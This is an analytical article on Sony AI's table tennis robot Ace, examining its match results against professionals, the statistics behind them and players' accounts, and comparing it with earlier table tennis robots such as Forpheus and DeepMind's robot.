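Sony AI describes all eight opponents as having a "current or recent" world ranking. Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki had no ranking in April 2026 and reached their best positions in 2017 or 2018. Sony AI does not say when they lost their rankings. Ace beat four of the five players with a current ranking. Kihara, at 26th among women, is the highest-ranked of the four. Hirano's career best of 5th is higher, but she reached it almost nine years before she played Ace.

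Ace won one of seven games against professionals in April 2025 and 37 of 53 in 2026, an improvement too large to attribute to luck. If its chance of winning a game had been the same in both periods, an improvement at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats games as independent, which somewhat overstates the certainty. The opponents also differed, although those in April 2025 were not exceptionally strong or weak for professionals. One of them, Kakeru Sone, had been the most valuable player in the men's T.League for half of the 2021–22 season.

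Hirano's matches are the latest that Sony AI has reported. In October 2026, the project page still listed only players from the 2025 events.

### Matches with and without external umpires

The June account contradicts itself about the umpires. Its main text names four umpires licensed by the Japanese Table Tennis Association and says they officiated at all the matches, but a note under the results says the matches against Nagao, Shiomi, Ono and Okano were internal assessments with no external umpires. The note is more specific, so it is probably correct.

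Sony AI does not say who umpired the internal matches. An umpire decides whether a serve was legal, whether it touched the net, and whether a ball hit the edge of the table. If Sony AI's own staff umpired, a few doubtful calls could have changed the result of a close game.

There is no sign that this helped Ace. It won 10 of 14 internal matches (71%) and 7 of 10 with external umpires (70%). It also won about the same share of games, 21 of 30 and 16 of 23. The opponents differed, so the comparison is rough, but many of the internal results were too lopsided for a few calls to matter. Okano lost his four games 11–5, 11–5, 11–0 and 11–3, and Ace's worst defeats, against Ono, were also internal.

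The matches with external umpires are still the better evidence. Their scores, with Ace's points first and the matches in the order Sony AI lists them, were as follows:

| Opponent | First match | Second match | Third match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kihara | 11–1, 11–3 | 11–6, 11–2 | 11–6, 6–11, 11–5 |
| Ryuzaki | 11–3, 11–2 | 9–11, 7–11 | 11–5, 7–11, 9–11 |
| Igarashi | 11–8, 5–11, 10–11 | 11–10, 11–5 | Not played |
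| Hirano | 11–6, 11–3 | 11–3, 11–7 | Not played |

Ace clearly beat Kihara and Hirano, outscoring Kihara 72 to 34 over seven games. Ryuzaki's matches were much closer than their first scores suggest. Ace won more points than he did (65 to 54) but lost two of the three matches, because it won its games by wide margins and lost the others narrowly. Against Igarashi, a single point decided two of the five games. If Ace had won the last point of their first match, it would have won both matches.

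Sony AI's April press release said that Ace had played three new professionals in March and beaten each at least once, and Bezmalinović repeated this in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. This was true of the umpired matches against Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi on 25 March. However, Ace also played internal matches that month against two other new professionals, Ono and Okano, and lost all three against Ono. Sony AI included these internal matches in its June account, seven weeks after the press release. Leaving internal tests out of an announcement is defensible, but anyone who read only the April version would have thought that Ace had beaten every new professional it played in March.

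Sony AI presents the June table as the full results against these eight opponents. Sony AI also says it trained Ace on shots from internal assessments against professionals, but does not say whether these were the sessions in the table. It may therefore have unpublished results from other matches against professionals.

### Ace's results against women and men

Ace won 13 of its 14 matches against women and 4 of its 10 against men. The 95% confidence intervals are 66% to almost 100% for women and 12% to 74% for men, calculated with the same exact method as for the April 2025 results. If Ace had been equally likely to beat women and men, the chance that at least six of its seven defeats would be against men is less than 1%.

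These figures treat the matches as independent, but they involve only four women and four men, and Ono alone accounts for half of Ace's losses to men. The results still support the view that Ace did better against the women, particularly because the women ranked much higher in the women's rankings than the men did in the men's. Ace did not lose a match to either of the two women currently in the world's top 35, while three of the four men, none of them currently in the top 190, beat it at least once.

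Among the men, ranking was a poor guide to the result. Ono had the lowest ranking of all eight players and won all six games against Ace. Okano, who plays for the same club and was 164 places higher in April, lost all four games two weeks later and won only 13 points. Ryuzaki, who had the best career ranking of the four men, did better than Okano but worse than Ono. One possible explanation is that Ace has particular weaknesses that Ono's style exposed and Okano's did not. The team might also have corrected something after the defeats on 4 March. Sony AI does not explain in its account how Ono won, although his matches may reveal more about the robot's limits than any of its wins.

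Sony AI's conclusion that Ace can "consistently" outperform professional players is therefore too broad. It fits the results against women well, but Ace won fewer than half of its matches against men. With so few matches, its true win rate against men could be well above or below 50%.

### The short format and the score at 10–10

Olympic singles matches are best of seven games, according to NBC Olympics, and Ace's matches against professionals in April 2025 were best of five. A best-of-three match gives the weaker player a better chance of an upset. If a player wins each game with probability g, and q = 1 − g, the chances of winning the match are:

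best of three: g² (1 + 2q)

best of five: g³ (1 + 3q + 6q²)

best of seven: g⁴ (1 + 4q + 10q² + 20q³)

A player who wins 40% of games would win 35% of best-of-three matches, 32% of best-of-five matches and 29% of best-of-seven matches. The differences are small, so the shorter format alone cannot explain why Ace did so much better than in April 2025.

Most opponents also played several matches in a day, so their games can be added together. Kihara and Ryuzaki each played seven games, as many as the longest possible Olympic singles match. If each session's games are counted in the order listed as one best-of-seven match, Ace would have beaten Nagao, Okano, Kihara and Hirano 4–0, and Shiomi 4–2 in the February session. It would have lost 4–0 to Ono and 4–3 to Ryuzaki, and its match against Igarashi would have been unfinished, with Ace ahead 3–2. The conversion is rough, because players pace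 themselves differently over one long match and had a fresh start after each short one. The results are nearly the same as the original ones, except that Ace loses its only win over Ryuzaki.

The scores show that the 2026 matches followed neither the ITTF's nor the T.League's rules exactly, and that the first player to reach 11 points won each game. Four games ended 11–10, which the T.League's rules allow but the ITTF's do not. The T.League starts deciding games at 6–6 and requires a two-point lead to win them, but Ace won two deciding games 11–0 and 11–5, and Igarashi won another 11–10.

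Sony AI implies that the April 2025 matches followed the same rules. If so, they may also have used this mixture rather than the league rules that Nature Asia names. In 2026, Ace won two of the four games that ended 11–10, so the rule at 10–10 gave it no overall advantage.

### Opponents new to the robot

All eight professionals were playing Ace for the first time, except Shiomi on her second visit. Like most of Ace's opponents in April 2025, they had to get used to its serves and strokes as they played.

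Dürr told Dunham that professionals are "very good at adapting to their opponent and finding weaknesses", and that the team was working on this problem.

Ryuzaki's results seem to show such adaptation. He won only five points in his first two games, then won four of the next five games. Igarashi, by contrast, won the first match and lost the second. Ace won the opening game of the first session against seven of the eight players, and 30 of the 45 games after that. Chance alone would produce an opening record this good about 23% of the time, so the results are at most weak evidence that the professionals improved as they got used to the robot.

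Shiomi's matches are the only published test over a longer period. She won one of four matches on 26 February, then returned 20 days later and lost both matches and all four games. Only the first game that day was close, at 11–10. Sony AI reports using a single policy network for all the 2026 matches, so Ace's rallying may not have changed much between her visits. Her results suggest that a few hours of experience are not enough to learn to beat Ace, but two sessions with one player cannot show what a professional would achieve with months of practice against it.

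A stronger test would have the same professionals return several times to play the robot while the team left it unchanged. Sony AI has published video highlights of a game against each of the eight, so future opponents could at least prepare by watching the robot play.

### Sony's court and players without a stake

Sony AI does not say where the 2026 matches took place, but they were almost certainly played on its own full-sized court in Tokyo. The team could calibrate the cameras there in advance and control the lighting, while the professionals were playing on an unfamiliar court. Professionals regularly play in new halls, but Ace has no published results from anywhere else. A tournament hall would have different light and air currents, and setting up 12 sensors around a table there would also be a challenge.

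The players volunteered their time, according to Sony AI, and their world rankings did not depend on the results. Some may have treated the matches as an experiment and tried things they would avoid in a tournament. Others may have felt pressure to win, since few professionals would want to lose to a robot on video. Neither effect can be measured from the published results.

Despite these limits, there is little reason to doubt the scores. As in April 2025, the players could dispute a false result, and Sony AI published seven defeats along with the wins. It is uncertain how closely Ace would match these results in longer matches, on other courts or against opponents who know the robot.

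### Hirano's estimate of Ace's rank

Ace cannot have a world ranking, because players earn their positions in international tournaments. After the April match, Sony AI asked Hirano, the player with the highest career ranking among the eight, where she would rank it. She thought it could reach the top ten among women but would be around 50th among men. She explained that it made no mistakes in steady rallies, but a man with a stronger serve or more power might break through its defence.

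Hirano has been ranked 5th in the world and finished fifth in the singles at the 2024 Olympics, so her view of how a top-ten woman plays deserves weight. But she had only just played Ace for the first time, over four games, and she was giving an impression in an interview that Sony AI conducted and published.

The results against women are consistent with her estimate. Ace won 10 of 11 games against Kihara and Hirano, who were ranked 26th and 31st at the time, and most of the games were one-sided. It has not played a woman who was in the top ten when they met, so the estimate is untested at that level. A top-ten player who had time to study the robot might also do much better than Kihara and Hirano did when they first played it.

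Her estimate for men looks too high. The 50th-ranked man would normally beat opponents ranked 193rd, 223rd and 357th, but Ace won only three of its seven matches against Okano, Igarashi and Ono. Its record against the four men looks more like that of a player ranked between 100th and 350th. This range is a loose guess because Ace faced so few opponents and its results were so uneven.

After the match, Hirano also asked, "Is there really anyone who can beat this?" Shiomi, Ono, Ryuzaki and Igarashi had all beaten Ace in the previous two months. "Some people are still better than this system," Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said in the account that Sony AI published the next day.

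## How Ace wins points: shot measurements and players' accounts

Hirano praised Ace mainly for its consistency in steady rallies. Dürr told Dunham that Ace learns in simulation instead of by watching people, so it "reacts differently from human players and creates surprising situations". Measurements from the April 2025 matches help show whether Ace wins points through consistency or surprise.

### Return rate and spin

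According to Sony AI, Ace consistently returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 revolutions per second. Top players can produce more than twice that much spin, exceeding 160 revolutions per second. Sony AI gives 75% as a lower limit across this range of spins, so Ace's average within it must have been higher than the 75% of incoming shots that Techlicious reports.

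Sony AI's announcements give no return rate for faster spins. Ace's opponents may have hit too few of those balls for a reliable figure, or Ace may have missed more of them, which is plausible because its spin readings become less accurate as spin rises.

SlashGear reports that people scored against Ace mostly with fast topspin shots. Kartikeya Walia, an engineering lecturer at Nottingham Trent University, wrote in The Conversation, in an article republished by Robohub, that the professionals exploited limits in Ace's reach, speed and handling of extreme or deceptive shots. Both accounts suggest that Ace was reliable against ordinary strong shots but weaker against the hardest ones.

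### Shot speed

Ace's fastest shot in these matches travelled at 16.4 metres per second, and the fastest opponent's shot it returned came at 19.6, according to JST. Sony AI and Walia both write that Ace can "return balls" at about the higher speed, which readers could mistake for the speed of Ace's own shots.

At a constant speed, Ace's fastest shot, at 16.4 metres per second, would cross the table in 167 milliseconds, and its opponents' fastest, at 19.6 metres per second, would cross in 140. Its opponents therefore had slightly more time to respond than Ace did, but these single extreme shots are a poor guide to a typical rally.

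### What the long rallies imply

Techlicious reports that rallies in Ace's matches averaged 5.0 shots, compared with 3.9 in matches between people, and concludes that Ace wins by wearing its opponents down.

A simple model can test this explanation. Suppose Ace returns a share a of the balls it receives, its opponent returns a share h, all serves are good, and each side serves half the time. If only shots that land count towards the length of a rally, then:

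Ace's share of points = (1 + a)(1 − h) / [2(1 − ah)]

average rally length = (2 + a + h) / [2(1 − ah)]

| Case | Ace returns | Opponent returns | Ace's share of points | Average rally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest | 75% | 75% | 50% | 4.0 shots |
| Ace is steadier | 80% | 75% | 56% | 4.4 shots |
| Ace's shots are harder to return | 75% | 70% | 55% | 3.6 shots |

A small improvement in consistency can win Ace many more games. If it returned 80% of balls instead of 75%, it would win 56% of points and about 72% of games to 11. Shots that were harder to return would bring a similar gain but shorten rallies. The long rallies are therefore evidence against surprising shots being the main reason for Ace's success in April 2025.

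They also do not show that Ace wore its opponents down. In the model, if rallies between evenly matched people average 3.9 shots, each player returns about 74% of balls. If Ace's opponents had returned the same share of its shots, Ace would have needed to return 86% of theirs for rallies to average 5.0 shots, and it would have won about two thirds of the points. But it won only seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals.

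The close scores make more sense if both sides missed less often than people do against each other. With both return rates at 80%, the model gives an average rally of 5.0 shots and an even split of points. Ace was steady, but its opponents probably also found its shots easier to return than a human's.

The model assumes that every ball is equally hard to return, which is unrealistic. Techlicious also does not identify the people in the 3.9-shot comparison. If they attacked more than Ace's opponents did, that alone would have made their rallies shorter.

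### Winning shots and serves

The human players hit their winning shots significantly harder, in the statistical sense, than their other shots. Ace's winning shots showed no significant difference from its others. Techlicious called them "statistically identical", which slightly overstates the result, because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. If Ace hit about a hundred winning shots and several hundred others, the test could easily miss a difference smaller than about a third of the usual variation between shots.

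The result still fits the way Ace chooses its strokes. A person who receives a high, slow ball recognises a chance to end the rally and swings harder. Ace's software samples a skill for each shot, and Sony AI describes no step for detecting such chances. Opponents therefore get no warning from a bigger swing, but they may also stay in the rally after a weak shot that a human player would attack.

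SlashGear reports that Ace scored with several kinds of shot, and Nature Asia attributes its points to different types of spin rather than simply to faster shots. An opponent who expects topspin but receives backspin will tend to hit the ball into the net, even if it arrives slowly.

Ace's serves are the best evidence that it could win points with shots that were hard to return. Torrente and colleagues report serves with up to 550 radians per second of spin, about 88 revolutions per second, and speeds of up to 6.7 metres per second. Against elite players, up to 21% of these serves won the point directly. That figure is a best case, and the 16 direct points in the April 2025 matches suggest an average of about 13%.

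Those direct points could account for Ace's whole advantage over the elite players. If the 13 games contained about 240 points and Ace won 51% of them, the score was roughly 122 to 118. Without the 16 direct points from Ace's serves and the eight from its opponents' serves, it would have been about 106 to 110, which suggests that Ace and the elite players were about even in the rallies. Torrente and colleagues also found that Ace won more than half of the rallies it started.

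### Hitting soon after the bounce

Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when moving back from the table would be better. Dürr told Sony AI that this habit "just emerged" from training and is "something that we don't particularly like".

Hitting the ball early puts the opponent under pressure even if the shot is not very fast. Suppose a ball leaves the table at 10 metres per second, and Ace hits it after it has travelled 0.3 m, returning it at the same speed to an opponent 3 m away. The ball reaches the opponent 0.33 seconds after the bounce. A player who lets the ball travel 1.8 m before hitting it has to send it 4.5 m. To reach the opponent in the same total time, that shot would need a speed of 30 metres per second, faster than any shot in Sony AI's published measurements.

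People also take the ball early, but this leaves them little time to judge the bounce and prepare a swing. Ace's fast reactions make it easier to keep hitting early, but a player further back has room for a longer swing and can use strokes that work best on a falling ball. Dürr thinks early hitting may narrow the range of Ace's shots.

Ace's training may explain why it hits the ball early. If later rewards count for less, a return that lands sooner receives slightly more reward than an equally good one that lands later. Ace may also have settled on early strokes before trying enough late ones in training. Dürr seems to favour this second explanation, since he expects more human-like timing as exploration improves. Sony AI has not reported how much the 2026 reward for moving early changed Ace's timing.

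### Balls that clip the net

A ball that touches the net can slow down, jump up or change direction after the receiver has begun to move. In a film accompanying the *Nature* study, Ace adjusts its swing to such a ball and returns it. Walia writes that Ace won the point against an elite player.

The net is 1.37 m from the end of the table. If the ball leaves the net at 5 metres per second, it passes the end of the table 274 milliseconds later. An elite player who takes 230 milliseconds to react has 44 milliseconds left for the stroke. Ace begins to respond after about 20 milliseconds. Even if its cameras take another 20 milliseconds to establish the ball's new path, Ace has more than 230 milliseconds to move its racket.

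TechRadar's *It totally blew my mind* links the correction to the privileged critic, which it describes as comparing what should happen with what actually happens. The critic runs only during training, so it could not have made this comparison during the match.

AIhub presents the response as evidence that Ace can handle rare situations, but the film shows only one successful return. Comparing Ace's return rate for all balls that clipped the net with its opponents' rate would show whether Ace is usually better than people at returning them.

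### Faster shots and more spin in 2026

The April 2025 measurements are of an earlier version of Ace. Peter Stone said Ace was not hitting as hard or with as much spin as people at that time, "but now it is", after improvements made by December 2025. Sony AI also reports that in the later matches Ace placed its shots closer to the edges of the table and played faster rallies.

In the early 2026 matches, Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals, but Sony AI found that it could not match their heaviest spin. This seems to contradict Stone, although the two comparisons involve different opponents. The 2026 professionals hit about as fast as the April 2025 players but with substantially more spin, so Ace could have caught up with the earlier group and still be behind the later one.

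Sony AI suggests that stronger players may tend to use heavy spin, in which case more spin could help Ace rise further in the rankings. The comparison between the two groups supports this, although players may have changed their style because they were facing a robot.

It is less clear whether steadiness still explains Ace's wins. Ace won about 68% of the points against Kihara. In the model, starting from return rates of 80% on both sides, Ace could have reached this share by returning 90% of balls while Kihara still returned 80%, or by staying at 80% while Kihara returned only 62%. The average rally would last about 6.6 shots in the first case and 3.4 in the second. Rally lengths from 2026 would help show which happened, but Sony AI's June account does not include them. Faster shots near the edges suggest that opponents missed more often, while Hirano's praise of Ace's consistency suggests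 that Ace missed less.

### An opponent without visible reactions

Mayuka Taira, the professional who lost to Ace in December 2025, found it hard to predict because it showed no emotion. "It's impossible to sense what kind of shots it dislikes," she said in comments that Sony AI gave to Reuters. A human opponent may look uncomfortable after a certain serve or move cautiously before the next one, but Ace has no face and its mechanical movements are unfamiliar.

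Hirano described the same difficulty. When she is ahead of a person, she attacks more because the opponent may be discouraged. When she is behind, she keeps to her usual game and hopes the opponent will get flustered. Neither approach seemed useful against Ace, because after a mistake it "just resets".

Hirano's account of how the match felt is credible, but it does not show how many points Ace's lack of emotion was worth. Ace's software has no known equivalent of discouragement, so she was probably right that she could not discourage it. But a player can also learn about an opponent from the ball, as Rui Takenaka did.

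Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten Ace and lost to it, found that when a serve had complicated spin, Ace's return did too. But Ace returned a "knuckle" serve, which has little or no spin, as a simple ball that Takenaka could attack with the next shot. Takenaka considered this the main reason for winning.

Takenaka's account is physically plausible because the rubber on Ace's racket can send part of an incoming ball's spin back to the opponent. If the ball arrives without spin, Ace must produce all the spin with its own stroke, and Stone acknowledged that in April 2025 Ace produced less spin than people did. Sony AI could test the account by plotting the spin of Ace's returns against the spin of the serves, and by counting how often the server won the point with the next shot.

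Takenaka's experience also qualifies Taira's statement. Taira was playing Ace for the first time, while Takenaka had faced it before the December tournament. A player can find a weakness by trying different serves and watching the returns, without reading the robot's reactions.

Hirano also found Ace hard to read because it stopped before it hit, a habit she associates with strong human players. The reward for moving early could have produced this behaviour.

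She won 19 of the 63 points, each because Ace failed to return a ball or made a faulty serve, so her remark that Ace made no mistakes in steady rallies cannot apply to all of their play. The remark is consistent with Ace being very reliable against ordinary shots and missing mainly when an opponent plays something harder.

### Nakamura's "impossible" shot

The best-known example of invention is a single backspin shot. GB News' *Table tennis playing robot annihilates elite players with 'impossible move'* reports that Kinjiro Nakamura, who competed at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics, watched Ace take a ball early and put backspin on it in a way he had never seen. "I didn't think it was possible," he said. He concluded that if a robot could play the shot, perhaps a person could too.

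Players often apply heavy backspin well behind the table, where the ball has slowed and they have time to bring the racket down behind and under it. This is harder soon after the bounce, when the ball may still be rising quickly and a small error in timing or racket angle can send it high or into the net. Ace has an advantage here because it measures the spin and can adjust its stroke within a fiftieth of a second.

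That advantage also makes Nakamura's conclusion uncertain. The shot proves that this return is possible at a racket speed humans can reach, but not that a person could see the ball, choose the stroke and time it accurately enough in a match. Players might manage it when they can predict the incoming ball, for instance after a serve that limits the opponent's options.

Reports of the remark also differ. GB News writes that "human experts" had considered the shot physically impossible, but quotes only Nakamura, who was describing his own expectation. GB News also says he spoke to the *Times*, while O'Brien writes that he told the researchers and that the *Nature* study printed his words. Walia writes that he played against the robot, but O'Brien and Nature Asia say he was watching.

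### What "unorthodox" means in practice

Jacobs describes Ace's timing and choice of shots as unconventional and attributes this to training that does not copy people. This is correct for Ace's rally strokes, which the policy developed by trial and error, but the balls it practiced against came from recorded human play.

The researchers measured three differences between Ace's play and human play. Ace hits sooner after the bounce, does not hit harder to win a point, and scores with a wider mix of shots. Only the first clearly involves unusual strokes. The other two concern how Ace chooses among strokes that may each look ordinary. Nakamura's shot may be new, but nobody has reported how often Ace plays such shots or how many points they win.

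Steadiness is the better explanation for how Ace kept up with elite players in the April 2025 matches, though its serves were also important. The long rallies and the ordinary speed of its winning shots both support this explanation. Ace's unfamiliar timing may have helped by making opponents hurry, but if it had often made them miss, the rallies would probably have been shorter.

### How far to trust the players' remarks

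Sony AI supplied or published most of this testimony. It gave Taira's and Takenaka's comments to Reuters, and Jacobs and Techlicious later used some of the same material, so the comments that appear in several outlets all came through Sony AI. Sony AI interviewed Hirano itself, and its June account includes her impressions but none from Ono, who won all six of his games and could probably have said more about how to beat the robot.

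The players were also guests who volunteered their time, and the team gave each opponent an award in appreciation. People in this position may be polite about their hosts' work without being asked.

Takenaka's comments deserve the most weight because they describe a specific weakness, which Sony AI had little reason to invent, and because recordings could confirm them. Taira and Hirano can reliably report what confused them, but they had little experience with Ace, so their general impressions may come as much from meeting it for the first time as from its lasting strengths.

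### Ace as a training partner

Hirano thought Ace was good enough for top players to use in practice. She had never seen adult players use the existing table tennis machines, which she considered far below human level. She expected some top players to want to use Ace if a training centre for them installed it.

Ball-throwing machines can repeat a chosen shot, but they do not respond to the player's return. Ace could do both. Its 2026 policy takes the aim and type of spin as input, so a coach could in principle ask for backspin to the left on every shot instead of a random mixture. Techlicious similarly suggests that players could tune a robot like Ace to attack a particular weakness, such as a poor backhand or trouble with heavy topspin.

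Ace would be less useful for some kinds of practice. It cannot yet match the professionals' heaviest spin, and because it hits the ball early, players would get used to a rhythm they rarely meet in tournaments. They also couldn't practice reading an opponent's stance or mood, which Taira and Hirano missed being able to do.

The coach Yamato Kawamata has played Ace since late 2023, and Sony AI says that Miyu Sasaki, one of the elite players who faced Ace in April 2025, has returned for several more matches. Sony AI has not reported whether these sessions improved their play against people. Researchers could test this by having one group of players train with Ace and a similar group train for the same amount of time with human partners, then comparing their results against opponents neither group had met.

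## Ace compared with other table tennis robots

Engineers have built table tennis robots since the 1980s. Most played on small tables, with slow balls, or with partners who helped keep the rally going, so their results mean little without a description of those restrictions.

### A narrow table and a slow ball

In *Alternative robotics*, Billingsley (1985) writes that the director of a British public research programme in robotics declared that robots could not play ping-pong. John Billingsley had been running contests for maze-solving robot mice, and a conference in November 1981 led him to look for a harder challenge. He published an article on the idea of a robot ping-pong contest in 1983, though Sony AI gives that year as the date of the first competition. In January 1985, the entrants met in Portsmouth with two bat mechanisms and a vision system, but nothing really worked. Billingsley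 expected the first serious contest later that year.

His rules made the game much easier for a machine. *A Biomimetic Approach to Robot Table Tennis* (Mülling, Kober and Peters, 2011) gives the table's size as 2 m by 0.5 m, about a quarter of the area of a standard table and a third of its width. The net was 25 cm high, and each shot had to pass through wire frames at the net and at both ends of the table. These limits kept the ball below about 10 metres per second, half the speed of a hard shot in Ace's matches, and meant that a robot never had to chase a wide ball.

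Even this reduced game was hard in the 1980s, mainly because cameras and computers could not follow the ball fast enough. Russell Andersson made the main breakthrough at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T. *Building fast, intelligent robot systems* (1988) explains that conventional robots of the time moved slowly and often replayed positions someone had taught them, and that Andersson's group built a ping-pong player to study faster robots.

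Andersson used a small six-joint industrial arm, the PUMA 260, and mounted a 45 cm stick between the arm and the racket to extend its reach. Four cameras recorded the ball 60 times a second. A ball travelling at 10 metres per second moves 17 cm between frames and crosses the small table in 12 frames.

*Understanding and Applying a Robot Ping-Pong Player's Expert Controller* (1989) describes how the controller of Andersson's robot started with a rough plan for the stroke and revised it as new measurements arrived. The controller looked for a plan the arm could carry out instead of the best possible one. Ace also revises its stroke during the ball's flight, but its policy learned to do this in simulation, whereas Andersson's team had to design the controller's rules.

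The publisher of Andersson (1988), *A robot ping-pong player experiment in real-time intelligent control*, describes the machine as the first robot able to play and even beat people. This does not conflict with Ace's later success, because Andersson's robot played under Billingsley's rules, which ruled out wide balls and hard smashes, the shots a good player would use against a slow arm.

Success on the small table encouraged optimism, and in November 1988 *Robots take up table tennis* (Verdon, 1988) reported that scientists expected robots to become unbeatable by humans, perhaps within five years. The favourite was Toughy, a Swiss robot that had beaten Charlie, a robot built in Portsmouth for less than $300, by 21 points to 13. The contests ended in 1993, when a team from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology won the last one with a light aluminium machine that had three sliding and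 three rotating joints. Mülling and colleagues write that the field had by then reached the limits of the available hardware, algorithms and cameras.

### Forpheus, a partner for rallies

The Japanese electronics company OMRON began developing its robot Forpheus in 2013 to help people of any ability enjoy a rally and improve, rather than to win points.

According to OMRON's *Delivering technology that helps individuals grow*, its engineers had noticed that about 30% of beginners failed at the serve and so never started a rally. For the fourth version of Forpheus, from 2017, they added a hand-like mechanism that tosses the ball, and based the mechanism's movement on slow-motion recordings of people. Advanced players tended to test the robot with a smash, which moved too fast for its cameras to pick up straight after the hit. The team trained the system to anticipate smashes much as human players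 do, by looking for signs in the player's body before the hit, such as the chest opening up, and to hold the racket in the predicted path as a block.

Forpheus first used a full-size table in its fifth version, in 2019. Engadget's *OMRON's redesigned ping pong robot no longer holds back* (2019) lists five cameras: two for the ball, two for the player and a high-speed one for the racket. Green marks on both sides of the racket helped the system identify the type of spin. OMRON's *5th Generation FORPHEUS's First Show @CES 2019* (2019) reports that this version could also return the ball with backspin or topspin strokes.

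Later versions of Forpheus rallied with visitors at trade fairs and took spin into account, so Walia is too harsh in naming it as an example of earlier robots that simplified the game with ball launchers, limited movement or no treatment of spin. Walia's broader point that the newer machines still play under constrained conditions is more convincing. For example, reading spin from a marked racket requires the opponent to agree to use one, while Ace reads it from the logo on an ordinary ball.

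Guinness World Records' *The record breaking robot that teaches humans how to play table tennis* recognises Forpheus as the first robot table tennis tutor and says it can play better than most humans. Long rallies are weak evidence that it plays better than most humans, because Forpheus tries to hit balls its partner can return. OMRON was still presenting the ninth version of Forpheus as a rallying partner in December 2024, four months before Ace's matches against elite players.

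### Tübingen's industrial arm

Researchers at the University of Tübingen worked on returning balls with different kinds of spin on a full-size table, which Billingsley's rules had largely made unnecessary. Their robot is a six-joint industrial arm from the German manufacturer KUKA.

Tebbe, Klamt and colleagues (2019), in *Spin Detection in Robotic Table Tennis*, compared three ways of estimating spin. Two used pictures of the ball's logo, and the third used only the ball's path. The path method fits a smooth curve to the measured positions, calculates the ball's acceleration from it, and subtracts gravity and drag. This leaves only the Magnus acceleration, which is caused by spin, so the computer calculates the spin from it. This method was the most accurate of the three, and the team used it on the robot.

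Tebbe and colleagues fired 90 balls from a machine and predicted where each would bounce, with and without an estimate of its spin. At the machine's highest topspin setting, the estimate cut the average error from 34 cm to 9 cm. For backspin, it cut the error from 17 cm to 4 cm. A robot that ignores spin can therefore misjudge where the ball will bounce by more than the width of its racket, and spin also affects how the ball rebounds from the rubber.

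The robot then rallied with a person who varied the spin, although the method is slow to detect the spin of a fast ball. By 2023, the laboratory had seven cameras, two of them event-based, and could measure spins of up to 175 revolutions per second on balls marked with a pattern of dots. *A multi-modal table tennis robot system* (Ziegler, Gossard and colleagues, 2023) said that table tennis robots could not yet compete with professional players.

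### Google DeepMind's 29 matches

The most important comparison for Ace is a robot that Google DeepMind described in 2024. It played full matches on a standard table against 29 people it had never faced, from beginners to tournament players, and the results give a rough estimate of its level.

Like Ace, the robot had eight joints, two sliding and six rotating. Its six-joint industrial arm, made by the Swiss company ABB, was mounted on two rails, a 4 m one for moving from side to side and a 2 m one for moving towards and away from the table. The racket had rubber with short pimples on the outside, which grips the ball less than the smooth rubber most players use. This makes it less sensitive to incoming spin, but it also produces less spin.

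The software worked on two levels. The lower level was a library of skills, each a small neural network trained in simulation for one kind of stroke, such as a forehand with topspin or the return of a serve. The system recorded how well each skill had worked against different kinds of ball. At the upper level, a controller decided once for each incoming ball which skill to use. It chose forehand or backhand, used the records to shortlist suitable skills, and picked one. During the match, it also adjusted its preference for each skill according to how well that skill was working against the current opponent. Like Sony AI, DeepMind's team improved its robot through a cycle of matches and retraining.

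The robot could not serve, so the human served every point. The rules were otherwise mostly standard, and each pair played three games. The intervals below use the same exact method as those for Ace's matches.

| Level of opponent | Matches the robot won | 95% interval for its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 7 of 7 (100%) | 59% to 100% |
| Intermediate | 6 of 11 (55%) | 23% to 83% |
| Advanced | 0 of 11 (0%) | 0% to 28% |

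DeepMind described its robot's performance as amateur human level, which fits the results well. The robot was about as good as an intermediate club player and clearly worse than the advanced players.

Backspin was a major weakness. Skilled opponents noticed it during their matches, and the team's measurements confirmed that the robot landed far fewer returns as backspin increased. Balls with backspin tend to stay low, and the software generally avoided bringing the racket close to the table. The robot also struggled to determine spin in real time. For serves, a separate network classified the spin only as topspin or backspin, while Ace receives the axis and rate of rotation.

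The difference between the two robots' results is probably not due to luck. Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, while DeepMind's robot won none of its 11 against advanced players. If both robots had the same chance of winning each of these 16 matches, Ace would get all three wins only about 2% of the time. This assumes the two groups of opponents were equally strong. Ace's opponents trained about 20 hours a week, so they may well have been stronger, which would make the gap between the robots wider.

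The serving rule accounts for some of the gap. In April 2025, about 7% of the elite players' serves won the point directly. If the elite players had served all of the roughly 240 points and Ace had done as well in the rallies as before, its share of points would have fallen from 51% to about 46%. It would then have won about 35% of games and 28% of best-of-three matches. Ace might have done even worse, because it could not have started any rallies with a difficult serve. Without its serve, Ace might have lost to most of the elite players, though probably not all.

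### Humanoids that rally

Starting in 2025, several groups taught humanoid robots to play table tennis. Unlike Ace, a humanoid has to avoid falling over as it hits the ball, so these projects test balance and footwork as much as table tennis.

In *HITTER* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, fixed a racket to the right wrist of a Unitree G1, a general-purpose Chinese humanoid with 29 motorised joints. They covered the ball in reflective tape so that nine motion-capture cameras around a full-size table could track it 360 times a second to within millimetres. A planning program predicted where and when the ball would reach the robot. A neural network then moved the arms, waist and legs, imitating a forehand and a backhand taken from videos of a person.

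The G1 rallied with a person for 106 consecutive shots. It aimed each return at the centre of the person's half of the table, where it was easy to reach, so the length of the rally measures steadiness and is only weak evidence of an ability to win points. The planner also did not account for spin.

HITTER was also limited by its speed. Its predictions became accurate to within the radius of the racket about half a second before the hit, and its model strokes took 0.86 seconds from start to contact. This was fast enough for its rallies, where the ball travelled at just over 5 metres per second. In a match between strong players, the ball often spends less than a quarter of a second in the air between hits, so it would pass the robot before a third of the swing was complete.

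The Chinese company AgiBot followed with a larger humanoid, the A3, which played autonomously on 15 June 2026. People's Daily Online's *中国の人型ロボット、卓球の完全自律対戦を実現* (2026) called it the first full-size two-legged humanoid to do so. AgiBot and Peking University used a camera that records at 20,000 hertz, and reported that the robot's visual response was ten times as fast as with conventional methods. The reported ball speed was again just over 5 metres per second.

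On 22 August, the A3 rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in an unscored exhibition at the opening of the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) describes the A3's software as the world's first motion-control algorithm for humanoid table tennis, but HITTER had appeared a year earlier.

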